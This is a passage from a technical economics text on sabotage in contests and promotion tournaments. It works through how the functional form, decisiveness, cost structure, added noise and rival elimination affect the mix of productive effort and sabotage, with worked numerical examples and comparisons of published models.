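A contestant can have a higher relative return to sabotage without gaining more from sabotage itself. In the second row, with r = 1, another unit of sabotage would raise either side's chance of winning by 0.78 points. Contestant 1's relative return is higher only because its next unit of effort would add less, 0.23 points compared with 0.39 for contestant 2. In the last row, the next unit of effort would add the same amount for both, and contestant 2 gains more from sabotage because its rival has more to lose.

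Adding a constant b to each side's output in the ratio form gives cases between the ratio and difference forms. With r = 1, the relative return to subtractive sabotage is then β(y₁ + b)/(y₂ + b). In the numerical case, contestant 1's relative return is 4 when b is 0 and 3 when b is 40, and it approaches 2, the difference-form value, as b grows. A leader's extra incentive to sabotage therefore depends on how much of a contestant's chance of winning comes from its output and how much comes from the constant.

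### What the published models assume

Most models of promotion contests combine the noise-based form with subtractive damage. In his overview, Amegashie writes a worker's output as effort plus luck minus the rival's sabotage, an approach he attributes to Lazear. Here β is 1, so with two workers the relative return is 1 no matter how far ahead one of them is.

A ratio formula, in which effort minus sabotage determines each side's share, gives the same relative return as the original formula only when the rivals have equal output, although Amegashie describes the two approaches as equivalent. If one worker's output is twice the other's, the leader's relative return is 2 under the ratio formula and still 1 under the original.

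Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, study three contestants when sabotage again subtracts from a rival's output. They show that a unit of effort raises a contestant's chance of coming first by as much as the combined gain from a unit of sabotage against each rival, because adding a unit to one's own output changes every gap by as much as taking a unit from each rival. With only one rival, effort and sabotage therefore raise the chance of winning equally, a relative return of 1.

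Workers may also differ in how good they are at each activity, as *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* (Chen, 2003) allows. *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2006) restates the formula. With two workers, contestant 2's output is a₂x₂ − ψ(b₁s₁) plus luck, where a₂ is contestant 2's skill at the job and b₁ is contestant 1's skill at sabotage. The function ψ rises ever more slowly, so each further unit of sabotage destroys less.

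The damage is still subtractive, since it does not depend on how much the victim produces. Contestant 1's relative return to sabotage is b₁ψ′(b₁s₁)/a₁, where ψ′ is the slope of ψ. This return depends on the worker's comparative advantage, so a worker who is twice as good at the job and no better at sabotage has half the relative return at any given level of sabotage.

Münster's own model replaces a₂x₂ with φ(x₂), so that effort may also have diminishing returns, and each rival's sabotage does separate damage ψ(s). The relative return against a single rival is ψ′(s₁)/φ′(x₁). If φ(x) = ln x and ψ(s) = ln(1 + βs), this becomes βx₁/(1 + βs₁), the same expression as for proportional damage in the ratio form. So a model that looks purely subtractive can contain the proportional one as a special case, at least when everyone makes some effort.

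Konrad's model of lobbying belongs in one of the two ratio rows. Amegashie's overview groups it with the ratio formula above, but that does not establish how sabotage does its damage in Konrad's model, because the same group includes two models that do not subtract sabotage from effort. In Amegashie's 2012 model, sabotage raises the rival's costs, and in the model by Amegashie and Runkel, it changes how much a player values winning.

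Raising a rival's costs is a kind of proportional sabotage. Suppose contestant 1's sabotage raises the cost of each unit of contestant 2's effort from 1 to 1 + βs₁. With a budget of B, contestant 2 can then exert B/(1 + βs₁) units of effort, which is the proportional formula with spending in place of effort. The damage is milder if cost rises with the square of effort, because doubling the cost parameter then divides the effort a fixed budget allows by about 1.4 instead of 2.

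But the budget itself may change if the victim learns of the sabotage before choosing how hard to work. Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2004) model this case with three contestants in *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests*. Each unit of a contestant's effort costs k·S, where k is the contestant's own cost parameter (not a measure of decisiveness) and S is the total sabotage received from the other two. Each contestant's chance of winning is their share of total effort.

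Suppose three contestants compete for a prize worth 90 more than losing. If everyone's unit cost is 1, each exerts 20 units of effort. If sabotage raises one contestant's unit cost to 1.5, the victim could exert 13.3 units by continuing to spend 20. But the victim cuts spending to about 11 and exerts only 7.3 units, while the other two raise their efforts to 22.

In Amegashie's 2012 model, which has the same order of moves, productive effort stops rising once the prize passes a threshold, and further increases in the prize raise only sabotage. In a simple two-player version, each player's chance of winning is their share of total effort, each unit of sabotage costs 1, and s units of sabotage raise the victim's cost per unit of effort to 1 + βs. Effort then stops rising once it reaches 1/β.

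*Rent-seeking contest with two forms of sabotaging efforts* (2020) compares sabotage that lowers the rival's chance of winning with sabotage that raises the rival's marginal cost, and finds that only the second affects productive effort. Such a result can arise in the ratio form with proportional damage, where it depends partly on what counts as effort. In the earlier lottery for a prize of 100, two equal rivals each exert 25 units of effort at a cost of 1 per unit. If each side's sabotage halves the other's output, both still exert 25 units, but only 12.5 count. If each side's sabotage doubles the other's costs, both still spend 25, which now buys only 12.5 units of effort. Spending and the chances of winning are the same in both cases, but measured effort falls only in the second.

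Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, model proportional damage in a contest between two players. They show that it can be converted into a standard ratio-form contest without sabotage, but with a more complicated cost function. The formulas above allow a similar conversion. Multiplying the top and bottom of the ratio formula by [(1 + βs₁)(1 + βs₂)]^r gives

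p₁ = z₁^r ÷ (z₁^r + z₂^r), where z₁ = x₁(1 + βs₁) and z₂ = x₂(1 + βs₂)

Halving a rival's output changes a contestant's chance of winning as much as doubling their own output. Each contestant therefore behaves as if building up a single strength, z, from effort and sabotage, using the lowest-cost combination that produces a given z.

Liu and colleagues also find that sabotage can be heavier when the players' productivities are close, and that the more productive player does not necessarily suffer more attacks. Both results fit the second row of the table of relative returns. A further unit of sabotage raises contestant 1's chance of winning by r·p₁·p₂·β/(1 + βs₁). The product p₁·p₂ is the same for both players and is largest when their chances are equal. Two players with the same sabotage costs therefore attack each other equally, even if one is much more productive, and they attack most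 when the contest is close.

The table below compares the models using the notation above. For models with more than two contestants, it shows the effect of a single saboteur.

| Model | What sabotage by contestant 1 does to contestant 2 | Place among the four cases |
|---|---|---|
| Lazear, in Amegashie's version | Output becomes x₂ − s₁, plus luck | Difference, subtractive |
| Chen | Output becomes a₂x₂ − ψ(b₁s₁), plus luck | Difference, subtractive, with diminishing damage |
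| Münster | Output becomes φ(x₂) − ψ(s₁), plus luck | Difference, subtractive, unless φ and ψ are logarithms |
| Konrad | Performance falls | Ratio |
| Amegashie's 2012 model | Unit cost of effort rises | Ratio, proportional in terms of spending |
| Harbring and colleagues | Unit cost of effort is multiplied | Ratio, proportional in terms of spending |
| Liu and colleagues | Sabotage has a multiplicative effect | Ratio, proportional |

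### Adding or multiplying a contestant's own efforts

Subtractive damage in the difference form allows a similar rearrangement. The gap between the outputs is

y₁ − y₂ = (x₁ + βs₁) − (x₂ + βs₂)

so each side's strength is its effort plus β times its sabotage. In this case, sabotage is just another way of producing the same thing. In the ratio form with proportional damage, effort and sabotage multiply each other, and more of one makes the other more valuable. This explains why the relative return in these two cases depends only on a contestant's own choices. The remaining two combinations allow no such separation, because the value of an attack depends on what the rival has.

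The wider literature on contests includes models in which a contestant's different efforts add up and models in which they multiply. In *Additive Multi-Effort Contests*, Hausken (2016) sums the contributions of each contestant's several kinds of effort and enters the totals into the ratio form. His example is an election campaign that employs speech writers, canvassers and specialists in negative campaigning, and that can still win without one of these. He contrasts this with earlier work by Arbatskaya and Mialon, who raise each effort to a power and multiply the results. In their example, a firm seeks favours from the government by becoming more efficient and by lobbying, and a firm that does only one of these has no strength.

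The two approaches start from different axioms about scale. Arbatskaya and Mialon require that the chances of winning stay the same if both contestants change any one kind of effort in the same proportion, such as by doubling their lobbying. This leads to the multiplicative formula. Hausken requires only that the chances stay the same if both contestants' total strengths change in the same proportion, which leaves open how each total is made up. A further axiom makes the efforts additive.

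The approaches also differ on whether having more kinds of effort wastes more of the prize. In the lottery for a prize of 100, each contestant spends 25 when there is only one kind of effort. Suppose a second kind, s, also costs 1 per unit and adds 6√s to a contestant's strength. By Hausken's formula, each contestant exerts 9 units of it, which add 18 to strength, and cuts the first kind from 25 units to 7. Each contestant's total spending falls to 16, because the first few units of the new effort add more strength than the same spending on the old. If strength is instead the first effort multiplied by √s, each contestant still spends 25 on the first kind and adds 12.5 on the second, for a total of 37.5.

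Neither formula describes sabotage naturally in general. In Hausken's, the damage a contestant does adds to its own strength and does not depend on how much the rival has produced. In Arbatskaya and Mialon's, a contestant who never sabotages cannot win against a rival who uses every kind of effort. The factor 1 + βs avoids that problem because it equals 1 without sabotage, but it still makes sabotage more valuable to a contestant who also works hard.

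## Does a more decisive contest favour sabotage over productive effort?

A more decisive contest can increase sabotage, but it usually increases productive effort as well, so sabotage need not grow faster than effort. Between two evenly matched rivals for a fixed prize, whether it does depends on how sabotage damages output and on the costs of the two activities. Beviá and Corchón (2024), in *Sabotage*, a chapter of their textbook on contests, write that a contest that responds strongly to effort may create a significant incentive for sabotage, so an organiser has to trade off meritocracy against sabotage. Chowdhury and Gürtler likewise note that contestants are more inclined to sabotage when the chance of winning is very sensitive to sabotage. Both statements concern the amount of sabotage, not its growth relative to effort.

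### Why decisiveness cancels

The parameters r and k dropped out of all four relative returns calculated earlier, and the reason is general. In all three forms, the outputs affect the chance of winning only through a single number, contestant 1's lead, m. In the difference and noise-based forms, m is y₁ − y₂. In the ratio form, it is ln y₁ − ln y₂. Contestant 1's chance of winning is then F(m), where F is an increasing function, and decisiveness determines how steeply F rises. By the chain rule,

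gain in p₁ from one more unit of x₁ = F′(m) · (increase in m from one more unit of x₁)

gain in p₁ from one more unit of s₁ = F′(m) · (increase in m from one more unit of s₁)

Only the slope F′(m) contains r, k or the density of luck, and it cancels when the gain from sabotage is divided by the gain from productive effort. The relative return to sabotage therefore depends only on how much each activity changes the lead.

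In the earlier example of the ratio form with subtractive damage, where the outputs are 80 and 40, another unit of sabotage raises contestant 1's chance of winning by four times as much as another unit of effort, whether r is 1, 3 or 10. With r = 1, as in the original example, effort adds 0.28 percentage points and sabotage adds 1.11. With r = 3, they add 0.37 and 1.48 points. With r = 10, they add only 0.012 and 0.049, because contestant 1 is almost certain to win anyway.

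The proof assumes that nothing else changes when the contest becomes more decisive. Closer refereeing, for instance, may help the better team win more often and also stop some fouls. Stopping fouls lowers β, and the effect of a lower β does not cancel out.

### Equilibrium between level rivals

Decisiveness can still change the mix by changing how much effort and sabotage the contestants choose. When two identical rivals make the same choices, each has an even chance of winning, so p₁·p₂ is ¼. With the squared costs introduced earlier and subtractive damage, the marginal rules for the ratio form are

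rV/(4y) = c·x and β·rV/(4y) = d·s

For the logistic difference form, they are

kV/4 = c·x and β·kV/4 = d·s

The noise-based form has g(0) in place of k/4. In every case, dividing one rule by the other gives

s/x = βc/d

The ratio of sabotage to productive effort doesn't depend on decisiveness, so a more decisive contest increases both in the same proportion. Outputs stay positive only if β²c is less than d. In the ratio form, sabotage must also be costly enough that neither side wipes out the rival's output to guarantee a win.

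Proportional damage gives a different answer. In the ratio form, the rules become

rV/4 = c·x² and β·rV/(4(1 + βs)) = d·s

and dividing them gives

s/x = √(c/d) · √(βs/(1 + βs))

The second square root is close to 0 when there is little sabotage and approaches 1 as sabotage grows. A more decisive contest increases sabotage, s, so sabotage per unit of effort rises from near 0 towards √(c/d). The table shows the equilibrium when V is 24 and c, d and β are all 1.

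| r | Effort | Sabotage | Sabotage per unit of effort | Each side's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 11.5 |
| 1/3 | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 | 10.5 |
| 1 | 2.45 | 2 | 0.82 | 7 |

Effort nearly triples between the first row and the last, while sabotage quadruples. Output, x/(1 + s), rises only from 0.58 to 0.82, because each side's sabotage destroys most of what the other's extra effort produces.

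The mix of effort and sabotage shifts because small amounts of each have different effects. In the ratio form, a contestant who doubles a tiny effort doubles their output, which greatly improves their odds for very little work, whereas a tiny amount of sabotage barely affects the rival. Effort is therefore the better use of resources when both activities are small. Once both are large, doubling either has nearly the same effect on the odds, so the choice between them depends only on their costs.

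With a prize of 24, the ratio reaches only 0.87 at r = 2, compared with its ceiling of 1, and by r = 2.3 either side would do better by dropping out. A larger prize brings the ratio closer to 1. With V = 1,000, it is 0.97 even at r = 1.

In the difference form with proportional damage, the marginal rules are

kV/(4(1 + βs)) = c·x and β·x·kV/(4(1 + βs)²) = d·s

Dividing them gives the same expression for s/x as in the ratio form. Greater decisiveness therefore again shifts the mix towards sabotage, but s/x still cannot exceed √(c/d).

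The effect of sabotage on productive effort depends on the form of the contest. To compare all four combinations, let V = 24, c = β = 1, d = 10, r = 1 and k = 0.41. Each contestant would then make 2.45 units of effort if sabotage were impossible. The last column shows the results with r and k halved.

| Form and damage | Effort | Sabotage | Output | Sabotage per unit of effort | The same, at half the decisiveness |
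|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, subtractive | 2.58 | 0.26 | 2.32 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Ratio, proportional | 2.45 | 0.42 | 1.72 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Difference, subtractive | 2.45 | 0.24 | 2.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Difference, proportional | 1.91 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

In the ratio form, when each side's sabotage subtracts from the other's output, both sides work harder, because a unit of output affects the odds more when outputs are small. In the difference form, the odds depend only on the gap between outputs, so lowering both does not change effort.

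Proportional damage also discourages effort by wasting part of each extra unit. In the ratio form, the greater value of each remaining unit exactly offsets this effect, so effort does not change. The difference form has no such offset, so effort falls by a factor of 1 + βs. Output falls by that factor twice, because contestants work less and sabotage destroys part of what they produce.

### When costs break the neutrality

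The fixed mix under subtractive damage depends on assuming that the cost of each activity rises with its square. If effort instead costs c·x^a/a and sabotage costs d·s^b/b, doubling k in the difference form doubles the value of the last unit of each. Effort then grows by a factor of 2^(1/(a − 1)) and sabotage by 2^(1/(b − 1)). Both double when costs are squared. If the cost of effort rises with its cube and the cost of sabotage with its square, effort grows by 41% while sabotage doubles.

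This may be realistic when contestants are already near the limit of what they can produce. A salesman who works 70 hours a week can hardly double his hours, but his employer can hire a second person to disrupt a competitor's sales.

A more decisive contest can also favour productive effort over sabotage. In Klunover's example, where only sabotage has a rising cost, two players who are both willing to sabotage each put in 22 units of effort and 2 of sabotage when r is 1. When r is ½, effort falls to 12 but sabotage stays at 2. Sabotage per unit of effort is therefore lower in the more decisive contest, at 0.09 compared with 0.17.

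Sabotage stays the same, as it does with a smaller prize, because the constant cost of effort fixes the value of a unit of output. This also holds when only one finalist is willing to sabotage. In that case, with r = 1, the victim puts in 22 units of effort and the saboteur 20, and each still wins half the time.

Similarly, in Chen's promotion model, a larger prize increases effort but not sabotage. Amegashie's 2013 overview attributes this to an assumption of linearity, and Chowdhury and Gürtler describe the assumptions behind the result as very restrictive. Under subtractive damage, decisiveness favours sabotage only if the cost of effort rises faster than the cost of sabotage, and these models assume the reverse.

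#### A fixed cost of starting

Some sabotage has a fixed cost, such as a bribe to an insider, that does not depend on how much sabotage a contestant does. The effect of this cost is easy to calculate in Che and Gale's linear version of the difference form, p₁ = ½ + a(y₁ − y₂), where a measures decisiveness. Under subtractive damage, the best amount of sabotage is βaV/d, which adds (βaV)²/(2d) to a contestant's expected payoff before the fixed cost.

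Let V be 100, c and β be 1, d be 4, and the fixed cost be 2. If a is 0.03, each side makes 3 units of effort. Sabotage would be worth only 1.1, less than the fixed cost, so neither side sabotages. If a is 0.05, each side makes 5 units of effort. Sabotage is then worth 3.1, which covers the fixed cost, so each side also carries out 1.25 units of it. Greater decisiveness increases only effort until a reaches 0.04, when sabotage jumps from zero.

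A designer who has seen no sabotage in a fairly random contest therefore cannot conclude that a more decisive one would have none.

#### A shared cost or budget

Effort and sabotage may also draw on the same limited time or energy. Amegashie's overview models this with a single cost function that rises with their sum, and sabotage displaces effort one for one. In that model, reducing luck increases total activity but still does not determine how contestants divide it between effort and sabotage.

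That result holds only if β is exactly 1. Contestants put everything into effort if a unit of sabotage destroys slightly less than a unit of output. If it destroys slightly more, they put everything into sabotage at any level of decisiveness for which a pure equilibrium exists.

*Dynamically Sabotage-Proof Tournaments* (Ishida, 2006) is more restrictive than a shared budget because each worker can choose only one of productive effort, sabotage or neither. Sabotage is more burdensome than effort and cancels the other worker's effort. If two workers have equal ability and each expects the other to work, effort and sabotage raise the chance of winning by the same amount. Effort is therefore better than sabotage, however large the prize or small the role of luck.

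Proportional damage in the ratio form gives a definite split even when the cost is shared. The last unit of each activity must improve the odds equally, which requires

x = s + 1/β

Contestants start to sabotage only once effort reaches 1/β, and they divide any further activity equally between effort and sabotage. If V is 24, β is 1 and the shared cost is (x + s)²/2, sabotage begins when decisiveness r is 1/6 and effort is 1. At r = ½, effort is 1.5 and sabotage is 0.5. At r = 1, effort is 2 and sabotage is 1. Without sabotage, effort at r = 1 would have been 2.45, so in this example one unit of sabotage reduces effort by 0.45, and total activity rises from 2.45 to 3.

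Decisiveness matters in this example only because it changes total activity. If each contestant had a fixed 3 hours that they could use only for effort or sabotage, they would devote 2 hours to effort and 1 to sabotage at any r low enough for a pure equilibrium.

### Can decisiveness play the part of the prize?

In the symmetric equilibria with squared costs, the decisiveness parameter (r or k) appears only multiplied by the prize V. Doubling decisiveness therefore changes behaviour exactly as doubling the prize would, provided that a pure equilibrium still exists, so results about large prizes can also apply to decisive contests.

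The most striking of these results is the threshold in Amegashie's 2012 model, beyond which a larger prize increases only sabotage.

To find out whether a higher r has the same effect, take the two-player version described earlier, with r at any value up to 1. Sabotage comes first, costs 1 per unit and raises the rival's unit cost of effort to 1 + βs. In the second stage, equal rivals each make

x = rV/(4(1 + βs))

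units of effort. In the first stage, another unit of sabotage is worth β·rV/(4(1 + βs)), which is simply βx. It costs 1, so contestants increase sabotage whenever effort would otherwise exceed 1/β. Below the threshold, where rV is less than 4/β, there is no sabotage and effort is rV/4. Above it, effort stays at 1/β and sabotage is rV/4 − 1/β.

Raising decisiveness has the same effect here as raising the prize. With V = 100 and β = 0.1, sabotage starts once r exceeds 0.4. Effort rises from 5 at r = 0.2 to 10 at r = 0.4 and stays there, while sabotage reaches 10 at r = 0.8 and 15 at r = 1. Spending on effort still rises beyond the threshold, from 10 to 25, but only because each unit of effort costs more.

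This pattern depends heavily on the constant marginal cost of sabotage. If sabotage costs ½d·s² instead, the first-stage rule becomes βx = d·s. Sabotage per unit of effort is then β/d at every r and V, and effort never stops rising. Amegashie's threshold is therefore more of a concern when sabotage is easy to expand than when each further act of sabotage is harder than the last.

#### When the two have different effects

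The prize and decisiveness are no longer interchangeable if the cost of sabotage depends on the prize. The heaviest punishment that many organisers can impose, as Chowdhury and Gürtler point out, is to take the prize away. Suppose that each unit of sabotage adds q to the chance of exposure, that a winner exposed as a saboteur forfeits the prize, that nobody else then receives it, and that sabotage has no other cost. In the difference form with subtractive damage, the marginal rule for sabotage is

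β · (k/4) · V · (1 − qs) = ½ · q · V

The prize appears on both sides and cancels. Once k exceeds 2q/β, the equilibrium is

s = 1/q − 2/(βk) and x = qV/(2βc)

A larger prize now increases only effort, and a more decisive contest increases only sabotage. A larger prize increases both the gain from sabotage and the loss from exposure, whereas greater decisiveness increases only the gain. With V = 100, c = β = 1 and q = 0.1, each side exerts 5 units of effort and does not sabotage when k is 0.2. Raising k to 0.25 leaves effort at 5 but increases sabotage to 2. Doubling the prize then doubles effort to 10 and leaves sabotage at 2.

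The two also differ when sabotage shrinks the prize itself. In *Rational Sabotage in Cooperative Production with Heterogeneous Agents* (2006), Beviá and Corchón study people who produce something together and divide the output. They find that, other things equal, dividing it according to contributions gives people more incentive to sabotage than dividing it equally.

A simple example shows how this can happen. Let two equal rivals divide a prize by the ratio form, let the size of the prize be proportional to the square root of their total output, and let each unit of sabotage destroy one unit of output. Effort increases both a contestant's share and the prize. Sabotage increases the share but reduces the prize. Its relative return is

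(2r − 1)/(2r + 1)

This is zero at r = ½, one third at r = 1 and three fifths at r = 2. Below r = ½, a saboteur loses more from the smaller prize than they gain from the larger share. The cancellation result therefore requires a prize of fixed size. Many promotions offer one, but the profits that partners in a firm share are not fixed.

### Adding noise as a remedy

If decisiveness increases sabotage, an organiser might reduce it by leaving more to chance. Labour economists have considered deliberate imprecision for a different reason, to stop contestants from working too hard. O'Keeffe, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (1984), in *Economic Contests*, study a firm that chooses both its prizes and how precisely it monitors its workers. They measure precision by how much another unit of effort raises a worker's chance of winning when two workers are level. Effort is efficient when

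precision × prize gap = value of a unit of output

If a unit of output is worth 10, a prize gap of 1,000 requires a precision of 0.01, and a gap of 10,000 requires 0.001. Small pay differences, such as those among typists, therefore require close measurement, while promotion to a senior post has to depend largely on luck. The firm can introduce this luck without drawing lots, by making spot checks less often or relying on more impressionistic evaluations.

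Their model has no sabotage, but the same trade-off arises when contestants can sabotage each other. Lazear's remedy is to narrow the pay gap, and in the symmetric equilibria with squared costs, halving the gap has the same effect on effort and sabotage as halving decisiveness. In the difference form with subtractive damage, either change halves effort, sabotage and output. With normally distributed luck, halving decisiveness means doubling the standard deviation of luck, so the organiser would have to add independent luck with a standard deviation about 1.7 times the existing one.

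How much productive effort this costs, and whether it reduces sabotage at all, depends on the conditions that determine the mix:

- In the ratio form with proportional damage, noise can be cheap. When V is 24 and c, d and β are 1, lowering r from 1 to 1/3 halves sabotage and cuts effort by 42%, but output falls by only 13%.
- With Klunover's costs, noise achieves nothing. Lowering r from 1 to ½ halves output and leaves sabotage unchanged.
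- If effort has a cubic cost and sabotage a squared one, noise can even increase output. Suppose that V is 4,000, c and β are 1, d is 10, and everyone has some output from routine work that sabotage can also destroy. In the difference form, lowering k from 0.05 to 0.025 reduces effort from 7.1 to 5 and sabotage from 5 to 2.5. Output above the routine level rises from 2.1 to 2.5.

Drugov and Ryvkin cite a result by Morgan, Tumlinson and Vardy that, without sabotage, total effort is highest at the smallest amount of luck that still allows a pure equilibrium in which everyone takes part. Some contestants drop out if there is less luck than this, and everyone works less if there is more. An organiser who adds luck to deter sabotage usually goes past this point and so gets less effort.

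Liu and colleagues calculate the best pay gap for a firm when damage is proportional. If sabotage is sufficiently ineffective or costly, the firm can still achieve the efficient outcome that Lazear and Rosen described. Otherwise, the best gap is smaller when sabotage is more effective and larger when it is more costly. Some sabotage remains at that gap only if sabotage is ineffective but has a relatively low cost.

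The example with a prize of 24 suggests why a firm would avoid strong incentives. Raising r from 1/8 to 1/3 costs each contestant about 7.7 per extra unit of output, but raising it from 1/3 to 1 costs about 32 per unit, because most of the additional effort only replaces what sabotage destroys.

Adding noise can reduce sabotage while leaving the pay gap wide enough to make competing worthwhile. If the gap is too small to justify the effort, contestants who can collect the loser's prize without working will do so. O'Keeffe and colleagues argue that a firm may therefore need a wide gap combined with imprecise monitoring. Ishida similarly finds that compressing pay to deter sabotage can lead less able workers to make no effort. In the ratio form with proportional damage and c, d and β equal to 1, a prize of 24 with r = 2 and a prize of 48 with r = 1 both lead to 3.46 units of effort and 3 of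 sabotage, but competing is worth only 1.5 more than dropping out in the first contest and 13.5 more in the second. Noise is also available when nobody can narrow the gap, as with a single tenured post.

The case for a noisier contest is even stronger if contestants who are caught sabotaging lose the prize. In the example with forfeiture, lowering k from 0.25 to 0.2 eliminates sabotage without reducing effort, whereas a smaller prize would reduce effort and leave sabotage unchanged.

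The main drawback of noise is that the best contestant wins less often. A contestant with twice the rival's output wins 67% of the time when r is 1 but only 56% when r is 1/3. Narrowing the pay gap does not change those odds.

The effect of noise on sabotage also depends on how the organiser adds it. Less frequent spot checks make it harder to see who is working well, which lowers k, but they may also make it harder to catch saboteurs, which lowers d. In the difference form with subtractive damage, sabotage is βkV/(4d). If fewer checks halve both k and d, sabotage does not change and productive effort falls by half.

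## What changes with elimination, large leads and more than two rivals?

Adding noise to a contest can backfire if sabotage can destroy a rival's output completely. In the ratio form, a contestant with no output is certain to lose to anyone who has some. A contestant who produces something can therefore guarantee a win by subtracting enough from rivals' output. This may take little sabotage in a noisy contest, because rivals produce little when they expect luck to decide the result.

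### Eliminating a rival

Suppose that V is 24, c and d are 1, and β is 0.2, so five units of sabotage destroy one unit of output. Between level rivals, the marginal rules then give 2.5√r units of effort and 0.5√r units of sabotage. The table compares following these rules with eliminating a rival who follows them.

| | r = 1/8 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort under the marginal rules | 0.88 | 2.5 |
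| Sabotage under the marginal rules | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| Payoff under the marginal rules | 11.6 | 8.75 |
| Sabotage that eliminates the rival | 4.4 | 12.5 |
| Cost of that sabotage | 9.8 | 78 |
| Payoff from eliminating the rival | 14.2 | −54 |

When r is 1/8, the attacker spends 9.8 on sabotage and needs only the little effort it takes to survive the rival's small attack. Eliminating the rival yields a payoff of 14.2 instead of 11.6, so the choices given by the marginal rules are not an equilibrium. No other pair of non-random choices is an equilibrium either, because elimination starts the same cycle as in an all-pay auction, where contestants drop out and come back.

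When r is 1, the rival's effort is nearly three times as high as when r is 1/8. Because the cost of sabotage rises with the square of the amount, elimination costs eight times as much, which is more than three times the value of the prize. In this example, elimination is worthwhile only when r is below about 0.16. Lowering r from 1 to ¼ therefore halves both effort and sabotage, but lowering it further to 1/8 destroys the equilibrium.

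Klunover proves that a large enough prize rules out elimination because, like higher decisiveness, it makes rivals put in more effort. In the first round of his example, a contestant who is willing to sabotage meets one who is not. The saboteur values reaching the final at about 18.4, and the rival exerts about 6.7 units of effort. Destroying all of that effort would cost the saboteur about 25, leaving a net loss of 6.8, whereas following the marginal rules gives a payoff of 3.8. In the final, where the prize is 80, elimination would become worthwhile if decisiveness, r, fell from 1 to about 0.31.

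The temptation arises because the ratio form gives a contestant with zero output no chance of beating a rival with any output. With r at 1/8, a contestant who loses 90% of their output still beats an otherwise equal, unharmed rival 43% of the time. One who loses 99% still wins 36% of the time, but losing the last 1% reduces the chance to zero. Few real contests work like this, except those where zero output means disqualification, as when a candidate fails to get onto the ballot. Adding a constant of 0.1 to each side's output in the formula removes the incentive in the example, because eliminating the rival would then cost 8.7 and raise the attacker's chance from 50% to only 57%.

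The logistic form has no such drop. As Hirshleifer emphasised, a side with no output keeps a chance of 1/(1 + e^(ky₁)), where y₁ is the opponent's output. If k is 0.147, evenly matched rivals choose the same effort and sabotage as in the first column of the table. Eliminating the rival again costs 9.8, but an attacker that maintains its own effort wins only 53% of the time, a gain worth 0.75. The rival's chance falls below 5% only if k·y₁ is about 3 or more. Proportional damage cannot eliminate a rival under either form, because it never reduces output to zero.

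### When contestants start to randomise

High decisiveness threatens the pure equilibrium in another way, by making competition so expensive that contestants would rather drop out. Sabotage brings this point closer. Suppose that damage is proportional and that costs are constant, at c per unit of effort and d per unit of sabotage. For level rivals in the ratio form, the marginal rules are

rV/(4x) = c and β·rV/(4(1 + βs)) = d

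Each side therefore spends rV/4 on effort. Once r exceeds 4d/(βV), it also spends rV/4 − d/β on sabotage. Subtracting both from half the prize leaves

V/2 − rV/2 + d/β

A contestant can always get zero by doing nothing, so this payoff must not be negative. The symmetric pure equilibrium therefore requires

r ≤ 1 + 2d/(βV)

With V = 100, β = 0.1 and d = 1, the limit on r is 1.2. At r = 1, each side spends 25 on effort and 15 on sabotage, for an expected net gain of 10. At r = 1.2, each side spends 30 on effort and 20 on sabotage, and the expected net gain is zero. Without sabotage, the limit on r would be 2.

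The limit falls because each contestant's strength is x(1 + βs), the product of two things contestants can spend money on. When sabotage is heavy, doubling the spending on both almost quadruples strength, so the contest behaves as if r were nearly twice as large. The term 2d/(βV) reflects the 1 in 1 + βs, which is the multiplier contestants have without any sabotage, and it matters most when sabotage is expensive relative to the prize. If βV/d is 2 or less, the limit returns to 2, and contestants do not sabotage at all before reaching it.

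Liu and colleagues prove that their contest with proportional damage has exactly one pure equilibrium. With constant costs, such a result cannot hold at every level of decisiveness, r, but the limit on r never rules out values of 1 or less.

*The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) proves that, without sabotage, no pure equilibrium exists if every contestant's r is above 2, even if the contestants are unequal. Under the marginal rule, a contestant with a chance p of winning spends r·p(1 − p)·V and expects to win p·V. It avoids a loss only if p is at least (r − 1)/r, which is more than half when r is above 2, so at most one contestant can be active. But with no active rival, that contestant would cut its effort to almost nothing.

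Splitting a contest into many rounds can have a similar effect. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) recounts an argument by Klumpp and Polborn about equal rivals who fight a series of battles, with the prize going to whoever wins the majority. Each side expects half the prize, so it spends no more than that. But in a long enough series, a side that outspent its rival throughout would almost certainly win, and the gain of nearly half the prize would exceed the extra cost. With enough battles, there is therefore no pure-strategy equilibrium, even if luck plays a large part in each battle.

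Beyond the limit, contestants randomise. In the extreme case, the all-pay auction, each contestant's total spending in the example with V = 100 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. One more unit of spending then raises the chance of beating the rival by one percentage point, which is worth one unit, so no level of spending in that range is better than another. Contestants put the first 10 units into effort and divide the rest equally between effort and sabotage.

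On average, each contestant spends 29.75 on effort and 20.25 on sabotage, almost the same as at r = 1.2. But a contestant does not sabotage at all one time in ten, and can spend as much as 45 on it. Seeing heavy sabotage in one contest and none in another therefore would not show that the second was less decisive.

Total spending also varies in the difference form with subtractive damage and squared costs, but the mix does not. A contestant minimises the cost of reaching any given strength by setting s/x = βc/d, provided that sabotage can push output below zero. In this case, therefore, decisiveness still leaves the mix unchanged when contestants randomise.

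Contestants who randomise may also use only a few levels of effort. Sorokin and Matros model a contest in which one parameter sets how strongly the leader's effort suppresses the trailing side's. In its mixed equilibria, two levels are enough. Expected effort rises and then falls as suppression becomes stronger.

### Large leads

When one side is ahead, a more decisive contest may give neither side much reason to raise its own output or reduce its rival's. In the ratio form, either adding 1% to a contestant's output or removing 1% of the rival's raises the contestant's chance of winning by about r·p₁·p₂ percentage points. Between level rivals this factor is r/4, which keeps growing with r. The table shows the case where one side has twice the other's output.

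| r | Leader's chance of winning | r·p₁·p₂ with outputs of 2 to 1 | r·p₁·p₂ between level rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 0.222 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 80.0% | 0.320 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 94.1% | 0.221 | 1 |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.031 | 2 |

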